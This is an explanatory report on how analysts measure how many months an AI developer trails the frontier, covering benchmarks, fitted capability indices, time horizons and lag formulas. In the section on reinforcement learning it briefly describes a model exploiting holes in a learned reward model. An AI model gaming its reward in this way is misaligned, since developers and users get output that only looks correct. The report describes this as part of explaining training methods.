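# Measuring how many months an AI developer trails the frontier, and what giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning would cost

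## What "months behind the frontier" means

An AI developer is "months behind the frontier" when its best model performs at a level that the leading model had reached that many months earlier. People cite these figures in arguments about competition between companies or countries, and about how long a new capability stays with the few firms that built it first. The figures nearly always come from test scores. On 3 December 2026, for instance, the best model that anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337 on a capability index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. An older Anthropic model had reached 337 about three months (93 days) earlier, so Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind.

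### Benchmarks, the frontier and open weights

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, a common one, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Benchmarks often disagree about which model is better. When Kimi (2026), Moonshot's AI service, launched Kimi K3, it reported that the model scored almost ten points below Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, and seven points above it on SWE Marathon, a coding test. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores.

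The frontier is the highest capability score that any publicly released model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that score. The frontier rises only when someone releases a better model, and it never falls. Unreleased models do not count, though Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. "Open-weight" means less than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can test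 an open-weight model as much as they like, but they depend largely on what its developer chooses to report to learn how it was made.

### Three ways to train a model

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a short function that returns the largest number in a list.

In imitation training, the developer shows the model an example, such as a correct function that a programmer wrote, and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each successive piece of that text. Pretraining does this with huge amounts of text of every kind. Moonshot pretrained its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to its report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning then does the same with a smaller set of chosen demonstrations. At both stages, the training signal depends on how well the model predicts the example, not on whether a function the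 model wrote itself would run.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. In the version that uses human preferences, the model writes two functions and a person picks the better one, perhaps because it is easier to read. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such choices to predict what people will prefer, then trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the weak point of this method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, describes a learned reward as an approximation with holes that the model being trained can find. For example, a tidy function that fails on negative numbers might score very well.

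Outcome-based RL replaces the predictor with a check on the result. The model writes a function, a program runs it against a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Researchers often use the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, gives some other checks that would serve: whether a move is legal, or whether an answer matches the known one. The study uses a popular algorithm, GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and scores every attempt. In its usual form the algorithm then compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

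advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model makes eight attempts at the function and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the passing attempts more probable and that of the failing ones less probable. Nobody has to supply a correct function. If the passing attempts began with a page of working, the update reinforces the working too. This is largely how developers make reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

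If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Outcome-based RL therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, and in current practice that model comes from imitation training. A developer that gave up outcome-based RL would skip a late stage of the usual process but keep the earlier ones. How strict such a commitment might be, including whether it would allow RL from human preferences, is a separate question. Outcome-based RL also needs tasks with checkable results, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but, as *What Broke & Why* concedes, mostly lacking in general helpfulness.

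### Two gaps on one chart

On a chart with dates along the bottom and capability up the side, the frontier looks like a staircase. In a hypothetical example, it is at 100 points in January, and new releases raise it to 110 on 1 April, 120 on 1 July and 130 on 1 October. On 1 October, a trailing developer also releases a model, which scores 110.

The vertical distance from the trailing model up to the staircase is the score gap, here 20 points. The horizontal distance, from the trailing model back to the day the staircase first reached its level, is the lag. The frontier got to 110 on 1 April, so the lag is six months. In symbols, if *F*(*t*) is the frontier on date *t*, and the trailing developer has score *s* on date *D*, then

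score gap = *F*(*D*) − *s*

lag = *D* − *T*, where *T* is the earliest date on which *F*(*T*) ≥ *s*

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the same *D* − *T* rule and adds a caution about reading it. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had a score of 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then had 60. A lag of 3.4 months locates the trailing model in the frontier's past, and a reader who hears only that number does not learn how far the frontier has climbed since.

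The two distances also change for different reasons. The score gap changes only when somebody releases a better model, whereas the time lag grows by a day every day that a developer releases nothing. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, though its score had not changed. A lag quoted without its date, or without a note on whether it refers to the day of release, can easily be off by a month. The lag can also keep growing while a developer improves. A developer that starts level with the frontier but gains 30 points a year while the frontier gains 40 will be three months behind after one year and six months behind after two.

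People prefer months mostly because points have no meaning outside their own scale. Mozilla reported the distance between the best open and closed models in September 2026 as three points on one index and five on the ECI. When Epoch AI reported an average gap of about 7 ECI points in October 2025, it added that this was similar to the step between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. It compared the 8 points it found in May 2026 to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Months can be understood without such comparisons, and they fit the question that a government or a company tends to have, which is how much time it has before a capability becomes widely available.

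The drawback of measuring the gap in months is that the result also depends on how fast the frontier improves. In the imagined chart, 20 points equal six months only because the frontier gains 10 points a quarter. If the frontier gained 20 points a quarter, the same gap would be three months, though the trailing model would be no better and no closer in score.

The lag can be measured backward or forward in time. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, o1-preview was the first model to pass certain levels, and R1 was the first open model to pass them, about 4.3 months later. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this case to separate two questions. The backward-looking question, asked in January 2025, is how old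 the best open model's performance is, which can be answered immediately. Someone asking the forward-looking question in September 2024 would want to know how long open models will take to catch up, and nobody could have known that until it happened. The post measures the backward-looking lag, as Raschka does. People who want to know how much time they have are asking the forward-looking question, and a backward-looking figure answers it only if the lag holds steady.

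### Why open-weight models are the usual test case

Most published lags compare open-weight models with closed ones, largely for practical reasons. Several developers have released many open-weight models, with public release dates. Because the weights are a fixed file, an outside tester can run the same model months later and check an earlier result. The LessWrong post used 17 benchmarks and about 110 crossings of a score level. Independent scoring also helps, but there is less of it than one might expect. In the post's own audit, only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent evaluator that ran every model under comparable conditions. One of the six is GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI ran 16 times per model. Several of the older benchmarks rely mainly on scores that developers reported for their own models.

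The open-weight lag also matters in itself, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its work on the subject, includes an October 2026 report in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the same model level with closed models from about half a year earlier. Across all subjects, estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about three to ten months, depending on the tests and the rule used to interpret the results.

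### What the open-weight lag leaves out

These figures don't measure what a developer would lose by giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), because the leading open-weight developers still use it. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes an RL stage in which the model improves by interacting with real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes using RL with verifiable rewards to train the model's tool use, and using RL to teach it to divide work among subordinate agents. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, presents new RL algorithms for agents and infrastructure to run RL more efficiently. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) also describes RL as central to the later training.

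The leading models on both sides of the comparison were trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, so the gap between them can't be used to measure how much that training helps.

A mixture of other factors separates the two groups. Compute is an obvious candidate. Epoch AI lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for training Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a figure it labels "speculative". The ratio is about 11 (own calculation). Data is another candidate. The LessWrong post suggests, as a guess, that the big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. Talent may also matter, and so may distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An April 2026 Epoch AI newsletter considered both talent and distillation as ways for Chinese and open-model companies to keep up.

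The measured lag depends on when both the trailing developer and the frontier laboratories release their models. Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Raschka dates the model by the public release of its weights and gets a lag of 95 days at release; using the opening of the service would give about 84 days (own calculation, 95 minus 11). Epoch AI warns that closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, which makes the measured gap smaller than the real one.

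Some of the open-weight lag may still come from outcome-based RL, if closed laboratories do more of it or do it better, but published scores don't show how much. Even if they did, that figure would reflect the effect of doing less outcome-based RL, whereas a developer that trains mainly by imitation would do little or none. Such a developer might also have as many chips and as much data as anyone at the frontier. Its lag could therefore be longer or shorter than the open-weight lag.

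Measuring the lag of an existing developer takes different evidence from estimating the lag of a hypothetical one. For an existing developer, the models are public and the release dates are known. The difficulties are choosing a scale, choosing a rule for turning scores into dates, and dealing with benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models because they all score near the maximum. No frontier-scale developer that forgoes outcome-based RL has released a model to score, so researchers must first estimate what such a model would score, chiefly by comparing models that have had reasoning training with models that have not. They can then compare that estimate with the frontier's past scores to find a date. Any error in the estimated score carries through to the date. On the imagined chart, a 10-point error moves the answer by three months.

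## Choosing a scale on which to compare models

Choosing a different scale can double the measured lag. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index that yaroslavvb used, it matched GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old. But in Epoch AI's September 2026 table of ECI scores, GLM-5.2 has 152.0, below GPT-5.4's 156.5. The first model in that table to reach 152.0 was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, which makes the lag 6.9 months (own calculation).

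The measured lag depends on which tests go into the scale and how its makers combine them, because these choices determine whether GLM-5.2 scores level with GPT-5.4 or below it. Changing the scale's units, for example by multiplying every score by ten, would leave the lag unchanged.

### A single benchmark

The simplest scale is the score on one benchmark, usually the percentage of answers a model got right. This suits a narrow question, such as how far a developer's models trail at fixing software bugs, as long as the period is short and the testers tested every model the same way.

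A single benchmark can compare models only over a short period, because it separates only models whose ability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI's published scores on three mathematics benchmarks show this. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Meta's small LLaMA-7B got 11% and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 92% in early 2023, so the test easily separated those two. On a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, GPT-4 got 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7% in June 2024, and GPT-5 got 91% in August 2025. On FrontierMath, whose problems go up to research level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 1% and GPT-5 got 27%. None of the three benchmarks could track progress over the whole two and a half years.

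A test's designers can widen its range by mixing easy and hard questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a wide mix leaves few questions at each level of difficulty, which makes the results noisy. Adding more questions reduces the noise at every level.

A model's score on a test depends on how it is run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of the mock AIME problems in its ordinary mode and 78% when it could spend up to 32,000 tokens on thinking first. Scores also depend on other settings, including the wording of the prompt and the "temperature", which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. Epoch AI once ran a model 16 times and got a mean score of 0.55, give or take 0.03, which did not match the scores reported elsewhere. It attributed the difference to settings, and added that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. A lag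 computed from scores that different people collected may therefore partly reflect differences in how they tested the models.

### An average of several benchmarks

Averaging makes the result less dependent on the quirks of one test. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes, uses nine tests in four categories, and each category supplies a quarter of the total:

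| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt v2, hard subset (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) |

Most of these tests are scored by the share of tasks done correctly. AA-Briefcase, which sets office work from simulated business projects, uses a rating like those in chess, based largely on comparing pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 to put it on the same scale as the other scores. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, so it scores 0.25 on this test, which adds 3.75 points to its total (own calculation).

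An average of test scores works well for comparing models on sale at the same time, because one organisation gives every model the same tests under the same conditions and the arithmetic is easy to follow. But the weights are a matter of judgement. Someone buying a programming assistant would have no reason to limit coding to a quarter of the total, and different weights could easily reverse the ranking of two models with different strengths.

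Comparisons over time are harder because the tests change between versions. If Artificial Analysis swaps an easy test for a hard one, every model's average falls although no model has changed. A score of 50 therefore represents a different level of ability in each version, so searching both versions for the day the frontier "first reached 50" would produce a meaningless date.

For this reason Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index for comparisons over time. Raschka chose it for his lag estimates because it puts old and new models on a common scale. The scores of 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from this index. They are not percentages and can't be compared with Intelligence Index scores. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to plot open-weight models by release date and the Intelligence Index to plot models by size.

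### A fitted index

A plain average requires every model to have been run on every benchmark. Over several years that never happens, because nobody runs hundreds of old models on each new benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. There were 6,802 possible scores, so about four fifths were missing (own calculation).

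Their solution, on which Epoch AI built the ECI, is to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both puzzles and players have ratings, so two players who solved different puzzles can still be ranked. School examiners have the same problem when students take different exams, and they developed a statistical method for it called Item Response Theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this method as the starting point for the ECI.

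Each model has one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where exp(*x*) is the constant *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%. A model well above the difficulty scores close to 100%, and one well below it scores close to zero.

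The slope sets how quickly the score climbs between those ends. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steeper slope makes a benchmark better at separating models near its difficulty but shortens the time it stays useful.

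A small invented case shows how models that never took the same test can end up on one scale. Three models, X, Y and Z, have these scores on two benchmarks:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 80% | 20% |
| Z | not tested | 80% |

Averages don't help here because X and Y took different sets of tests. Both average 50%, although Y did far better on the only test they share.

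For simplicity, suppose that both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Rearranging the formula then gives *C* − *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 80% puts it 1.39 above and 20% puts it 1.39 below. If Easy has a difficulty of 0, then X, which scored 50% on it, has a capability of 0, and Y, which scored 80%, has a capability of 1.39. Y scored 20% on Hard, so Hard's difficulty is 1.39 above Y's capability, at 2.77. Z scored 80% on Hard, so its capability is 1.39 higher still, at 4.16.

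X and Z are now on the same scale, and the formula also predicts their missing scores, about 6% for X on Hard and about 98% for Z on Easy. These results depend on Y, the only model that took both tests. Without Y, the difficulty gap between Easy and Hard could be any size and the remaining scores would fit equally well. A fitted index therefore needs plenty of overlap in the tests that models took. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

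In the toy case the four scores fit perfectly, but real scores never do. Suppose X gets 20% on Hard instead of 6%. X and Y are now equal on Hard and far apart on Easy, and no choice of capabilities, difficulties and slopes can reproduce that. Ho and colleagues therefore look for the closest fit. They start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusts them all together, in a few seconds, to minimize the sum of the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values.

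The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if the index rises steadily over time, that trend comes from the scores and not from a prior assumption. This makes a fitted index the natural choice for comparisons that span several years or include models with incomplete test results.

The scale still depends on which benchmarks people happened to build and run. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit, even though the questions would be the same.

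### Anchors and margins of error

In the toy case, Easy's difficulty of 0 was an arbitrary starting point. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would change no expected score, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also leave the scores unchanged. The scale therefore needs two values set by convention, as the Celsius scale has for the freezing and boiling points of water.

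Ho and colleagues fix their scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If X and Z were the anchors in the toy case, with X at 130 and Z at 150, Y would be at 136.7 (own calculation). Epoch AI chose 130 and 150 only to get numbers in a convenient range, and may revisit them. GPT-5's 15% higher score therefore does not mean that it is 15% more capable in any useful sense. Epoch AI also warns that scores can shift slightly at each refit, even for models with no new data. The scale has no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

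Differences between scores mean more than the scores themselves. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Under the formula, such a gain multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope by about eight, whether the model starts at 100 or 140 (own calculation). This does not establish that a gain from 140 to 150 is as hard to achieve, or as useful, as one from 100 to 110.

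Each ECI score also has a margin of error. The intervals in Epoch AI's September 2026 table come from a method called the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of having collected slightly different data. Each round draws a new list of the same length at random from the observed scores, so some scores appear more than once and others drop out. It then fits the index to the new list and records every model's capability. After 500 rounds, the middle 90% of a model's values form its interval. In the toy case, some rounds would lose Y's score on Hard, and Z's capability could then take almost any value. Models with few scores tend to have wide intervals for the same reason.

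In the September 2026 table, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. These results are too close to show which model was ahead. Qwen3-Max has 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, because Epoch AI rescales each bootstrap round to put them back at 130 and 150. Every other model's interval therefore describes its position relative to those two. The intervals also cover only the random variation from resampling scores already in the collection, so they don't show whether the tests as a group favour one kind of model.

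In 2026 Epoch AI replaced the bootstrap with a Bayesian model, keeping the same formula and anchors. The computer now draws thousands of sets of values instead of looking for the single best one, and sets that agree better with the observed scores turn up more often. A model's ECI is its average over the draws, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each benchmark has its own level of noise, which is greatest in the middle of the range. If scores on a test typically differ from the formula's prediction by 10 points when it predicts 50%, they differ by 6 points when it predicts 90% (own calculation). The method can't handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI trims perfect scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index is sensitive to how this trimming is done.

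*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the switch. Each draw contains a capability for every model, so the share of draws in which one model beats another estimates the probability that it is more capable. Separate intervals for the two models don't give that probability, even when they overlap.

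### Task length

An ECI of 160 means nothing to someone who has never used a model at that level. The time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025, has a unit that everybody knows. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly software work, and times skilled people doing them. It then has the model attempt each task and records whether it succeeds. Models usually do better on tasks that people finish quickly, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve is

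chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply it falls. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and a *b* of 1. It has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

This is the ECI's logistic function again, with ln *h* as the capability and ln *t* as the difficulty. The ECI estimates difficulty from other models' scores, while METR measures it by timing people on the tasks.

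A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of all one-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80% success rate would have to read the curve at a higher point, which in the example above cuts the horizon to 15 minutes. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be two minutes or all night.

Charts of time horizons normally have a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The curve itself also treats going from one minute to two as equal to going from one hour to two. Horizons have grown by repeated doubling, and steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A change of pace shows up as a bend, such as the possible shortening of the doubling time from seven months to four in 2024, a METR finding that Ho and colleagues cite. On an ordinary axis, steady doubling makes a curve that stays near zero for years and then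 rises steeply. GPT-5's horizon is about 48 times GPT-4's (own calculation, using the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted between their index and the time horizon), so an ordinary axis that put GPT-5 at a height of 48 centimetres would put GPT-4 at one.

That conversion also tests whether the two scales measure something similar. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, then checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. The same test on 18 individual benchmarks with enough data gave a median of 62%, and a few, including the coding test SWE-Bench Verified, were worse than useless as predictors. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The agreement between the two scales is reassuring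 but less impressive than it looks, because any two measures that rise with each generation of models will be strongly correlated.

A time horizon suits questions about work, such as when a model could take over a task that now takes an engineer an afternoon. It is less practical as a general scale for measuring lags. Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, so time horizons are available for fewer models than ECI scores are, and a lag measured on software work may not hold for medicine or law.

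### What one number hides

All these scales place models on a single line, but a model may do better on some benchmarks than its overall capability implies, and worse on others. Ho and colleagues found a pattern in these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-Bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their expected scores and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that scores vary mainly along two dimensions. The first is general capability. Burnham calls the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

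Still, the single number works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The ECI is most misleading for narrow models, which Epoch AI warns may get a low ECI even when they are very capable.

An average can also hide large differences between categories. In Raschka's example, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall on the Intelligence Index, but 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total and, on this scale, the same lag, but it would be useful for quite different things.

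The problem is worse for a developer that gives up outcome-based RL, because its models would probably lose ability mainly in mathematics and programming, where results are easiest to check. Suppose that giving it up lowered a model's score by 20 points on every coding test and had no effect elsewhere. The Intelligence Index, which gives coding a quarter of its weight, would fall by 5 points. An index made only of coding tests would fall by 20, and a test of factual recall wouldn't change. All three results would be correct, but they measure different abilities, so anyone estimating this developer's lag has to say which abilities the estimate covers.

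One remedy is to compute a separate score for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. If a model has a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, it does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. For cybersecurity, which the general index barely covers, Epoch AI adds 34 benchmarks and fits everything again.

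These scores can show that one developer is strong in mathematics and weak in software relative to others, but not which field is advancing faster. Epoch AI scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so if all developers doubled their rate of progress in mathematics alone, the mathematics index would not show the speedup.

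## Turning a score gap into months

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 157.33 in Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI table. When Moonshot opened the service on 16 July 2026, the frontier was 162.48, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so Kimi K3 was 5.15 points behind. An analyst can convert that gap into months by looking up a date in the frontier's history, dividing the gap by the frontier's rate of progress, or reading a date off a trend line. These three methods give 4.4 to 5.1 months for Kimi K3, but they can differ by several months for other models. For time horizons, analysts use a separate method based on doubling times.

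### Kimi K3 by three recipes

**Look back.** Find the first leader whose score is at least as high as the trailing model's, and count the time since its release. These are the most recent leaders in the September table:

| Frontier model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 |
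| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 |

GPT-5.3 Codex scores 1.1 points lower than Kimi K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro is the first to score higher. The time from 5 March to 16 July is 133 days, or 4.4 months (own calculation).

**Divide.** If the frontier gains a steady number of points a year, then

lag in months = 12 × score gap / frontier's gain per year

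Epoch AI puts the gain at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Its published trend line rises by 14.2 points a year, so a gap of 5.15 points corresponds to 12 × 5.15 / 14.2 = 4.4 months (own calculation).

One way to measure the lag is to count from the date when the frontier's trend line reached the trailing model's score. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through 13 models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, each of which had the highest score on the day it came out. The line starts at 137.30 on 12 September 2024 and rises 14.2 points a year, so it takes (157.33 − 137.30) / 14.2, or 1.41 years, to reach Kimi K3's score of 157.33. It reaches that score on about 10 February 2026, which is 5.1 months before 16 July 2026 (own calculation).

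The trend line gives a longer lag because the actual frontier had fallen slightly below it. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 since 9 June, but the line kept rising. Extended to 16 July, it reaches 163.4, which puts Claude Fable 5 itself 0.8 months behind the frontier even though it was still the leading model (own calculation). Some of this gap occurs with any such line, because the line passes through models on their release days and keeps rising between releases, while the actual frontier stays flat. If leading models arrive at regular intervals and fall exactly on the line, the trend-line lag exceeds the look-back lag by half an interval on average.

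All these figures date Kimi K3 from the opening of the service. People could not download it until 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights, as Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded that day and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported the next. The eleven days affect two of the results (own calculations):

| Recipe | Months behind, from 16 July | Months behind, from 27 July |
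|---|---|---|
| Look back | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Divide | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Trend line | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Division gives the same answer on both dates because neither score changed in between. Moonshot had a model at this level by 16 July at the latest, so that date is better for comparing developers. The 27 July date is better for measuring when the capability became available to anyone with the hardware.

Error in the score affects the lag more than either choice does. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Measured from 16 July, the look-back lag is 7.1 months at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 months at the top (own calculation, treating the leaders' scores as exact).

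### Why the recipes can disagree

Kimi K3 is a favorable case. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.0 and was the best open-weight model in late April 2026. On 22 April it was 5.1 months behind by looking back, 6.4 by division and 7.7 by the trend line. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the next day, and the result by division rose to 9.1 months while the other two did not change (own calculations).

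Division reacts this way because it depends on the latest leader, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored well above the trend. Division also assumes that the frontier rises at a steady pace, but it rose at about 20 points a year between Gemini 3 Pro in November and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, then by less than one point in total over the following four months. Dividing Kimi K3's gap by 20 points a year instead of 14.2 would give 3.1 months instead of 4.4 (own calculations).

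Looking back has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for how far the matching leader is above the trailing model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0, two points below Gemini 3 Pro, but was matched to Gemini 3 Pro's date because no earlier leader had scored that high. GPT-5 Pro had reached 150.3 in October, so any score above that and up to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1 would have produced the same lag.

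A small change in score can therefore leave the date unchanged or move it by the full length of one model's lead. Epoch AI found that 17 models took the top place on the ECI from February 2024, starting with Claude 3 Opus, to June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. GPT-4, which came before them, led for 352 days. The next-longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* credits the finding to Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee. Epoch AI counted any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so a stricter test would give somewhat longer leads.

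With a new leader every seven weeks, looking back can place a model to within a month or two. During GPT-4's long lead, this method was much less precise. On 22 July 2024, the best open-weight model in the September table was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, with a score of 125.3. The first leader at or above that score was GPT-4, so the lag was 16.3 months. The next day, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 129.0, just above GPT-4o and just below the month-old Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lag fell to 1.1 months (own calculations), but open models had gained only 3.6 points, which few people would describe as fifteen months of catching up.

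Re-estimating the index can have the same effect even when no new model is released. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.1 had 149.94, just below GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150. The matching leader was therefore GPT-5, released eight months before GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026. By September, new data had raised GLM-5.1 to 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The matching leader became Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag on the same day fell to 4.6 months. On the trend line, the revision amounts to only 0.8 months (own calculations).

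When a developer's score is an estimate, the trend line is the safest of these methods. An error of one ECI point changes the answer by about 0.85 months anywhere on the scale (own calculation), whereas under the look-back rule it could change the answer by nothing or by a few months. However, the trend-line result depends on the line, including where it starts. For an existing model with a well-measured score, the look-back rule has the advantage of identifying a real product that people could use on a known date.

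### Time horizons

A time horizon grows by doubling, so the natural measure of the distance between two models is the number of doublings that separates them. If the frontier model can handle tasks four times as long as the trailing model can, the distance is two doublings. Multiplying by the time the frontier takes to double gives the lag:

lag = doubling time × log₂(frontier horizon / trailing horizon)

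where log₂ of a ratio is the number of doublings it contains. This is the division recipe again, applied to the logarithm of the horizon.

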